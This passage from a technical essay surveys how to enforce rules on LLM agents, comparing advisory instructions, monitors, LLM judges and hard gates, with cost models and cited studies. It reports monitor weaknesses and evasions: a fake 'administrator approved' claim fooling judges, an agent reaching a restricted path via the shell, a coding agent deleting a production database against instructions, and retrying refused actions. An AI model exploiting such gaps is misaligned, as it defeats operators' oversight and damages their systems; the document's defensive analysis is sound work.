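"The output must not depend on secret data" isn't a property in the formal sense, which is a condition that each run meets or fails on its own. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily each time. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the possible outputs don't depend on it. A second program always outputs the secret bit, which breaks the rule. Every run of the second program is also a possible run of the first, so no single run can show that the rule was broken.

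Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about a whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. Secrecy is one example. A company's promise that response time will average under a second across all runs is another, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

Pandey and colleagues apply this to an assistant that schedules meetings. It may reveal when its user is free or busy, but not why. Compare two runs:

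| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Free and busy times | The same | The same |
| Reason for a busy time | An ordinary meeting | A confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Both offers are acceptable on their own. The problem is that the offer changed when only the reason did. The rule for any two runs t and t′ is:

low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

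Here low(t) is the request and other open inputs, hi(t) is the private calendar, and D selects the part of the calendar the assistant may use, which is the free and busy times. The last term, α(obs(t)), is the relevant part of what the assistant discloses.

Any run compared with itself satisfies this rule. A monitor that checks runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't raise any alarm, however intelligent it is.

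Pandey and colleagues had nine language models judge ten such scenarios, three times each. When the models judged one step at a time, eight never blocked anything. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in 3 of 30 trials, and also in 1 of 30 harmless ones. When the same models could compare both runs, eight detected the problem in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17. The scenarios were artificial, but the models failed on single steps because they lacked information, and a better model would lack it too.

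In practice, operators enforce a stricter rule that applies to a single run. Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file is one example, and ActPlane's data labels work similarly. Forbidding the scheduling assistant to send anything after it reads the private calendar would stop the leak, but the assistant could then no longer propose any meeting. A milder rule against copying private text into a message would not stop the leak, because "slot 11" contains no private text.

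It is better to give the assistant a calendar that shows only free and busy times, so that the reasons for the busy times can't affect its offer. Pandey and colleagues note that this also gives up any legitimate benefit from knowing the reasons.

An auditor can also run the agent many times and change only the secret. Since a language model's output varies from run to run, one difference between two runs proves little. Pandey and colleagues found no leak in 80 scheduling runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. Their first analysis wrongly reported a leak because it counted a word that happened to appear more often in one condition. The assistant had offered identical slots in both.

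### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Schneider's monitor can only let a step through or stop it. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also suppress an action and release it later, or insert one that the program didn't request. The actions that take effect must satisfy the rule, and if a run already complies, the monitor must not change its meaning.

In one of their examples, anybody who takes apples from a market has to pay for them, either before or after taking them. If a buyer takes the apples first, a monitor that can only stop the buyer must either risk allowing theft or risk blocking an honest purchase. An *edit automaton* can delay the first action until the buyer pays, and then let both actions take effect together.

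An edit automaton can enforce any property that a program can decide, provided every run eventually ends. It holds back all actions until the sequence so far satisfies the rule. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that when runs may never end, an edit automaton can still enforce every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

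A shared repository gives an operator much of this power. The agent edits its own copy, which may be broken for hours, and the merge releases all the changes at once.

If each action must take effect before the agent can choose the next, but the agent can otherwise take its actions in any order, a monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can insert and suppress actions. Tool calls often work this way because the model needs the result. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide that the email should not have been sent.

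Having the harness insert an action is useful when doing it twice causes no harm. A harness that detects a failed test can file the report itself, and a second report from the agent does little harm. This covers every failure the harness can detect, without setting the agent a deadline to report it.

### Missing facts and rules about meaning

A rule can be a safety property and still be hard to enforce because the monitor doesn't receive the relevant facts. Schneider's rule about sending messages works only if the monitor recognizes every way to send one, and he warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An operator can often supply the missing facts. For example, a monitor enforcing a daily spending limit needs a clock that the agent can't set. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses small Python checks that read the current database as well as the tool call, so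 a check on refunds could look up whether the customer has already received a refund.

More facts don't help a machine check enforce a rule that depends on meaning. Under the rule "do not weaken the theorem", a program can detect an added hypothesis, but a person has to decide whether it weakens the theorem or corrects it, as in FormalFlow. Whether a change follows the rule "make only changes the user would want" depends on the user, who may not have an opinion until they see the change.

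A script for such a rule tests a *proxy*, a condition that a program can decide and that usually agrees with the rule. FormalFlow's scanners for suspicious names are proxies. The errors go both ways:

| Rule | Proxy | Wrongly refused | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not weaken the theorem | The text of the statement stays the same | Adding `0 < k` to a theorem that is false without it | Changing a definition that the statement uses |
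| Make only changes the user would want | The agent edits only the files the user named | Updating another file that the change would otherwise break | Removing a useful function from a named file |

### Eight rules compared

The strongest layer that can enforce a rule depends on whether a monitor can get the relevant facts, whether a program can tell from those facts if the rule is broken, and when a violation can be detected.

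| Rule | Are the facts available? | Can a program decide? | When does a violation show? | Strongest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept no proof with a placeholder | Yes, in the theorem's list of axioms | Yes | When the agent submits the proof | Gate: an axiom audit before the merge |
| Delete nothing in the data folder | Yes, to the operating system | Yes | Before the deletion | Gate: an operating-system rule |
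| Spend at most $500 a day | Yes, if all payments use one service | Yes, with a running total | Before the payment | Gate: a limit in the payment service |
| Commit nothing before the tests pass | Yes, if the monitor observes both tests and edits | Yes, for a specified test command | Before the commit | Gate: a rule on the commit |
| Eventually report every failure | Only for failures that a tool detects | Yes, for those failures, once there is a deadline | Never, without a deadline | Gate on submission, for the version with a deadline |
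| Output must not depend on a secret | Not in a single run | Not from a single run | Only in a comparison of runs | Gate on access to the secret, for the stricter version |
| Prefer clear names to short ones | Yes | No, only their length | In the finished code, where it is easy to fix | Evidence check: a style review |
| The formal statement must match the paper | Yes, in the two texts | No | When the agent writes the statement, though readers may miss it | Evidence check: a comparison with the paper |

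For rules about reporting failures and about secrecy, the gate enforces a different rule from the original, and the operator has to decide whether the two are close enough. A team can also require an expert's approval before merging a formal statement, but that gate enforces only the approval.

### A language model as the judge

One could object that the two rules without a gate in the table only need a better judge. A language model can check whether a formal statement matches a paper. If the harness or the repository blocks everything the model rejects, the model's verdict is part of a gate.

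This is true, and Schneider's result doesn't rule it out, but using a judge replaces gaps in coverage with a risk of error. A script misses every deletion command its author didn't list, while a judge can recognize an unlisted command but can also get a familiar one wrong. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) similarly finds that verification with language models is easy to scale but lacks formal soundness, meaning that approval doesn't guarantee that the work is safe.

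Ray describes a judge by its *miss rate*, the share of violations it allows, and its *false-block rate*, the share of acceptable actions it refuses. The judge gives each action a risk score, and the operator sets the threshold at which it refuses. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false blocks. Further processing of fixed scores can't improve on the best trade-off those scores allow.

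He measured this for 23 judges on 97 ordinary requests and 35 attackers' goals. To keep misses below 10%, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, had to refuse 78% of the ordinary requests. With a 5% target, the method refused everything for every judge. This second result is weak evidence about the judges, because each calibration used only 17 or 18 attacks, too few for the method to certify a 5% miss rate for any judge. The items were also short instructions without context, and Gemma-2-9B is a small model from 2024, so a current model judging real tool calls could do much better.

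In a second experiment, Ray put two small judges in front of a working agent for 949 trials each:

| Judge | Calls refused | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45 | 25.4% |
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Model with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge stopped most attacks by refusing most calls. The other judge interfered much less, but its effect on attacks could have been due to chance.

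Stronger models do well on clear cases. All nine judges in the scheduling study blocked an obvious attempt to forward information to an outsider in all 30 trials. An operator can also estimate a judge's error rate from labelled examples, but can't easily estimate how many cases a script's author forgot.

However, that estimate applies only to cases like the examples, and an attacker may be able to write part of what the judge reads. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, whereas the same claim would have no effect on a spending limit.

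A model is probably still better than any script at checking whether a statement is faithful to a paper, since a script can test little of what matters. But FormalFlow's automated reviewers caught some defects at once and others only after weeks, so a team that let such reviewers admit statements without a human audit should expect some wrong ones to get through.

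## Choosing the layer for a given rule

Agent developers have to decide how to enforce hundreds of small rules, such as which tools the model may choose from and what form its reply must take. They seem to choose based more on how easy a check is to write than on how much harm a violation would do.

### How existing systems choose

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 40 popular open-source agent systems, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. They located 496 *call sites*, the places in the code where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. Each call site has its own constraints. If the model picks a tool, for example, it must be one that the program offered. Weng and colleagues sorted the constraints by how firmly the program enforces them:

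| Level | What the program does | Share of 5,017 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | Asks the model to comply and never checks | 21.9% |
| Code-checked | Tests the value and rejects or repairs a bad one | 70.5% |
| Capability-bound | Withholds the means of breaking the constraint | 7.6% |

Language models extracted the constraints from the code and cited the lines that supported each one. The researchers reviewed a sample of the results. The study included 17,428 such judgments.

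Programs enforced 78% of the constraints in code, counting constraints on when to call the model, on the request and on the reply. For 67% of the 1,617 constraints on the request, programs only asked the model to comply.

Code cannot check some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully. But 268 of the prompt-only constraints were *syntactic*, meaning they concerned only form, which code can always check. They made up 13% of the 2,074 syntactic constraints and about a quarter of all prompt-only constraints, and occurred in 27 of the 40 systems. For example, TradingAgents, which analyzes financial markets, prompts a model for at most eight indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

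Programs did not protect the highest-stakes calls better than others. Weng and colleagues class a call site as *decision-relevant* if the model's output can determine what the program does next or run as code. At those sites, 20.5% of constraints were prompt-only, compared with 22.1% elsewhere, and 6.7% were capability-bound, compared with 9.8%. In 18 of the 23 systems with enough constraints to compare, decision-relevant sites had no stronger protection than other sites. The label is only a rough guide to the stakes, because a call that picks the next heading in a report would count the same as one that runs a shell command.

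Counting checks also overstates how well they work. Another group of agents read a description of each call site's purpose, without seeing the code, and listed the constraints it should meet. Although 82% of call sites had code checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met every constraint listed for them. That figure depends on how demanding the lists were, but some of the gaps are plain mistakes. STORM, a research assistant, asks a model to answer "Yes." or "No." to whether a topic is appropriate. Its code then tests only whether the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model replies "no" in lower case.

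Weng and colleagues traced 1,697 of the gaps and found that most were harmless from a security point of view. Closing the gap would break or narrow a route to real harm in only 114 cases (7%). Those cases came from 60 underlying faults, and tests triggered 38 of them. Patches of 1 to 366 lines stopped the original exploit in all 38 and fully closed 23. The 7% excludes gaps that only lower the quality of the work, so a larger share may matter to users. Still, the results favor adding code checks in selected places rather than everywhere.

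### Six questions, in order

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) classifies ways of enforcing a rule by how precisely the rule is defined, how firm the enforcement is, and where in the system it happens. A list of forbidden words is precise, so a fixed check can enforce it, whereas "prevent hateful speech" needs a trained classifier that will sometimes be wrong. Baracaldo calls relying on an advisory rule *Pretty Please* enforcement.

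A team choosing a layer also needs to know how much harm a violation does and how much legitimate work a check would block. These questions cover both:

1. Can a program decide whether an action breaks the rule?
2. Can anyone undo the harm?
3. How often does the agent break the rule when it has only an instruction?
4. How often would the check block legitimate work?
5. Does the check sit in every path to the effect?
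6. Who can edit the check?

This order saves effort because nobody needs to measure how often a check wrongly blocks actions if no program can perform it. One example is the rule "Never commit secrets or tokens", which Yan (2026) found in a public `CLAUDE.md` file and reports in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*.

A program can detect some violations of a rule against committing secrets. Many services issue access keys in a fixed format that a scanner can recognize, but a password such as "sunshine7" looks like ordinary text. Claude Code's built-in controls don't help because they match commands and file paths, not the contents of a commit.

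This is typical. Yan examined 481 such files and estimated that a built-in control could enforce only about 4–16% of the security rules retrieved from them, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule. A control didn't count if it would also block many safe actions. Yan gives three reasons why a rule may have no match, and each suggests a different remedy. If the control lacks a fact, the operator can try to supply it. If the rule has a clear answer but needs extra code, someone can write a hook. If the rule requires open-ended judgment, it needs a model or a person. In its code review guidance, OpenAI similarly recommends tests and linters for whatever code can check and written repository rules for the rest.

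Some rules should have no check. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns users' corrections into lasting rules. The system uses a program to check simple requirements, such as a word limit, and a language model to check rules about meaning. If it can't produce a check that passes its own tests, it keeps the rule as guidance. If the rule's meaning is unclear, it leaves the rule inactive. Operators should also know which rules have no check, and an instructions file doesn't show this. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that reports such rules as unsupported.

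Whether anyone can undo the harm from a leak depends on what leaked. A developer can cancel an access key within minutes, so if the key has limited permissions, it may be enough to scan each commit afterward and raise an alarm if the key appears. That scan may come too late for customers' medical records, because nobody can recall them once strangers have copied them.

An agent is more likely to break a rule that goes against its habits, as in Harness-IF. Wording may matter too, since models appeared to follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y" in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026). *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites an experiment in which the rate of unauthorized tool calls was 48.5–68.5% when a prompt alone restricted the agent, and 4.0–37.0% when the prompt listed the permitted tools. The rate was zero when a proxy removed unauthorized tools from the list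 the agent received.

Better wording is therefore worth trying before building a check, but operators have to measure the result with their own agent. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that compliance with instruction files differed between Copilot, Claude Code and Codex, and recommends testing each combination of file and agent. Differences between the projects might explain some of the variation.

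The scanner will also block legitimate work, such as a test file containing a made-up key. OpenAI tested its code reviewer on known violations and on safe examples that resembled them, and a team can test a scanner the same way. TellOnce's compiler generates three to nine cases for each new check and rejects the check if it gets any of them wrong. That should catch gross errors, but a check with a 28% error rate could still get even nine randomly chosen cases right.

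A scan on the developer's machine can miss changes, because Git has an option to commit without running it. A scan on the server that hosts the shared repository covers every change that reaches the repository. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports a similar gap in Gemini CLI. In the mode that bypasses approvals, its file tool still checked paths but its shell did not, and the model reached the restricted path through the shell in all five runs.

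A check can run every time and still have no effect. Weng and colleagues found that the policy component of Skyvern, a browser agent, rejected a particular click in every run, but the code that performs clicks never read the rejection.

Secret scanners usually have a list of exceptions, and an agent that can edit the list can exempt secrets in its own code. This problem is hard to avoid when agents write everything. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product for which Codex wrote every line, including the tests and the configuration for automatic checks.

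For this rule, the answers suggest using a server-side scan that refuses recognizable keys, with a protected list of exceptions. An instruction and a review would cover everything the scanner can't recognize.

### What advice and a gate cost

A simple model shows how the answers combine. All the values here are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Actions in the period | 1,000 |
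| v | Share of actions that break the rule when the agent has only an instruction | 1% |
| H | Harm per violation | Varies |
| m | Share of violations the gate misses | 5% |
| f | Share of legitimate actions the gate blocks | 2% |
| B | Cost of one false block | $10 |
| K | Upkeep of the gate for the period | $500 |

With advice alone, the expected cost is the number of violations times the harm of each:

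N·v·H

With a gate, the operator pays for the violations it misses, the legitimate actions it blocks, and its upkeep:

N·[v·m·H + (1 − v)·f·B] + K

Suppose each violation costs $5,000. With advice, the agent commits ten violations, which cost $50,000. The gate lets through an average of 0.5 violations ($2,500), blocks about 20 legitimate actions ($198) and costs $500 to maintain, for a total of $3,198.

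If each violation costs only $5, advice costs $50. The gate still blocks the same legitimate actions and needs the same upkeep, so it costs about $700.

Setting the two costs equal gives the harm at which they break even:

H = [N·(1 − v)·f·B + K] / [N·v·(1 − m)] = 698 / 9.5 ≈ $73

Changing one value at a time shows what matters most:

| Change | Break-even harm per violation |
|---|---|
| None | $73 |
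| The agent breaks the rule in 10% of actions | $7 |
| The agent breaks the rule in 0.1% of actions | $737 |
| The gate blocks 20% of legitimate actions | $261 |
| The gate misses half of all violations | $140 |
| The agent takes 100,000 actions, with the same upkeep | $21 |

A more obedient agent makes a gate less worthwhile, while a busier one spreads the upkeep over more actions.

Even when a gate saves $46,802, about 20 of the roughly 29 actions it refuses are legitimate, because legitimate actions are so much more common than violations. A manager who looks only at the refusals might conclude that the gate does more harm than good and turn it off.

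*Ring-0 by Default* gives real figures for comparison. The monitor in Codex CLI approved all 30 harmless actions in its tests, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 it monitored. These samples are too small to measure a rate as low as 2%, because even 30 approvals out of 30 are compatible with a false-block rate of almost 10%.

Monitoring also used about 6,000 input tokens (the units of text that companies charge for) per action in Codex CLI, and 30,000 to 180,000 in Claude Code. At an invented price of $3 per million tokens, monitoring 1,000 actions would cost $18 in Codex CLI and $90 to $540 in Claude Code. Adding $540 to the gate's cost would raise the break-even harm from $73 to $130. To reduce this expense, a monitor can run fixed rules first and call a language model only if they don't settle the matter, as *ElephantBroker* proposes.

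### What the cost model leaves out

Expected cost is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose a violation would cost $400,000 and bankrupt the company, but an agent with only an advisory rule commits one per million actions on average. Over 1,000 actions, the advisory rule has an expected cost of $400, while the gate costs about $720. Many owners would pay the extra $320 to reduce the chance of bankruptcy from about one in 1,000 to one in 20,000, just as they pay for fire insurance.

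The model also treats an agent's behavior as fixed, but an agent that is refused may try another way to get the same result. If a gate misses 5% of attempts, independently each time, an agent that tries ten variations has about a 40% chance of getting one through. A clear refusal message can stop the agent from trying again. Switching the agent's underlying model can change every rate at once, so the team has to measure them again.

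A single miss rate doesn't show which violations the gate misses. If a scanner catches every expired test key but misses the password to the customer database, the expected harm is much higher than the formula gives.

### Starting soft and hardening with evidence

A team rarely knows these rates when it writes a rule, but it can estimate some of them by running the check in report-only mode, as FormalFlow did with its scanners. Suppose the gate from the example runs this way for 1,000 actions and flags about 29, and a reviewer finds that about ten of those broke the rule. The team can estimate the false-block rate from the other 19 or so and fix their causes before the gate blocks any work.

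Reports don't show what the check missed, though. Only about one in 2,000 of the unflagged actions would be a violation, so finding missed violations by reading a sample would take a long time. It is quicker to plant known violations and count how many the check flags.

Another reason to wait is that the right rule may still be changing. Menzo and colleagues would let a physics agent write its own code while a method is evolving, then turn each part of the method into a tested operation with a fixed interface once that part is established. Similarly, if a project's folder layout changes every week, a gate that enforces where files belong will mostly block correct work.

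*Do They Do as They Are Told?* recommends aiming automatic checks at the kinds of instruction and the agents with the lowest compliance. That is a good way to find candidates, but the harm from each violation also matters. If an agent breaks a formatting rule in 20% of 1,000 actions and each violation costs ten cents, the damage is $20. If it breaks another rule in only one action out of 10,000 but each violation costs $50,000, the expected damage over the same 1,000 actions is $5,000.

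The team can decide in advance what would justify blocking, for instance by comparing the harm with the break-even value. If it doesn't, a check can stay in report-only mode for years while people learn to ignore it. ElephantBroker automates part of this decision by making its checks stricter after near misses. This responds quickly, but an agent whose legitimate work often comes close to a limit would face more and more refusals.

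### Blocking from the first day

Starting a rule in report-only mode makes sense only if the team can tolerate the violations it observes. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 commands a week to a live database, and one in 1,000 deletes data. A week in report-only mode then allows one deletion on average, and if there is no backup, the report comes too late to save the data.

A coding agent deleted a production database despite an instruction not to change anything. Baracaldo blames the operator for relying on that instruction when access control was available. The rule was precise, a program could enforce it, and the possible harm was obvious. Waiting to measure how often the agent disobeyed would have put the data at risk for little benefit.

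The main objection is that an untested gate may block so much legitimate work that people switch it off. A team can usually reduce this risk by testing the gate where violations do no damage. For example, the team can give the agent a copy of the database, count the legitimate commands the gate refuses, and correct the rule before allowing access to the live data. If no realistic copy exists, the gate can send doubtful commands to a person for approval.

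False blocks are also more acceptable when the rule prevents a large harm. In the cost example, a gate that blocked 20% of legitimate actions would cost $1,980 in false blocks per 1,000 actions. That would be too much to pay to enforce a formatting rule, but worth paying to protect a database the company can't replace. The gate would be a poor choice, however, if blocking a legitimate action could itself cause serious harm, for example by delaying an order for urgent medicine.

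Permanent harm may not justify a gate if it is minor, such as a spelling mistake in an email already sent to a colleague. Other harm looks reversible but becomes permanent if nobody notices it in time. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, a deleted record that nobody misses for 40 days is gone. To enforce a rule against deleting records, the team therefore needs either a gate or an evidence check that reliably detects deletions within 30 days.

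### Why Aria keeps style soft

Aria's rules about proof style are a good example of rules that should stay soft. The agent that polishes accepted proofs works to five criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Conciseness | Combine routine, repeated steps and remove steps that do nothing |
| Transparency | Keep each step readable, without one enormous combined command |
| Robustness | Don't depend on the number, order or automatic names of the goals |
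| Idiomatic style | Follow the library's conventions |
| Reuse | Use an existing lemma instead of proving the same thing again |

These criteria can conflict. Combining steps makes a proof shorter, but combining too many makes it unreadable, and no fixed rule determines when to stop. A poor choice also does little harm, because an awkward proof is still correct and anyone can rewrite it later. Robustness matters most in practice. A proof with a separate step for each of ten cases may fail when someone adds another, but Coq would report the failure.

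A false block could waste a lot of model time. The average Iris lemma took 321 seconds of model time, and the slowest took more than 4.7 hours. If Aria had used a gate to enforce style, it could have discarded hours of correct work because of its layout.

Kan and colleagues therefore stop after two rounds of polishing and keep the correct proof whatever its style. Coq checks every rewrite, so polishing can't introduce an error. The polishing agent also starts a new session with only the proof, not the history of earlier attempts.

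Kan and colleagues don't report how many proofs met all five criteria, so it isn't clear how well polishing works across the library. If it works poorly, the result is some untidy proofs.

### Four layers for one rule

Most important rules benefit from more than one layer. Consider again the rule that a finished proof contains no unproved step. A team could combine an instruction with checks like Aria's:

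- The project file tells the agent not to leave placeholders because other proofs will build on the result. It also tells the agent what to do if it gets stuck, which is to stop and report the remaining goal.
- A hook refuses any edit that adds `Admitted`, before the agent builds more work on it.
- When Coq rejects a proof, the harness returns the failing line and the open goal, so the agent can repair that step.
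- The gate accepts the theorem only if the proof assistant's kernel accepts the proof, the axiom audit passes and the statement is unchanged.

Only the gate determines what the team accepts. The other layers reduce how often work fails at the gate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent without the instruction uses a placeholder in 100 of 1,000 proofs, and that each rejection at the gate causes a five-minute delay. With the gate alone, the delays would total 500 minutes. If the instruction reduces the number of proofs with placeholders to ten and the hook stops eight of them within seconds, the gate rejects the other two and the total delay falls to about ten minutes. In both cases, no placeholder gets through, assuming the gate detects every one.

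An instruction can plausibly make that much difference. Yan cites earlier work in which removing one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%.

Rules help a reviewer more when the reviewer can check them. In Winninger's small backdoor experiment, all of the reviewing model's alarms were correct when it read the ordinary program. When it read the version with strict rules written into the code and had no lookup tool, 88.9% were correct. Adding the tool raised this to 95.7%. Winninger suggests the model raised false alarms because it had rules to apply but no efficient way to verify them.

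Each extra layer also adds another copy of the rule to maintain, and the copies can end up disagreeing when someone changes one and forgets another. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a system that reduces this problem by generating the checks from the instructions file. The system intercepts commands to enforce rules such as "Use pnpm, not npm", checks source code against style rules, and checks module dependencies against rules about the program's structure. The generated checks still need testing, because a mistranslated instruction can block good work or let a violation through. If the copies disagree, the gate's version determines what the team accepts, so a person should review that copy most carefully.
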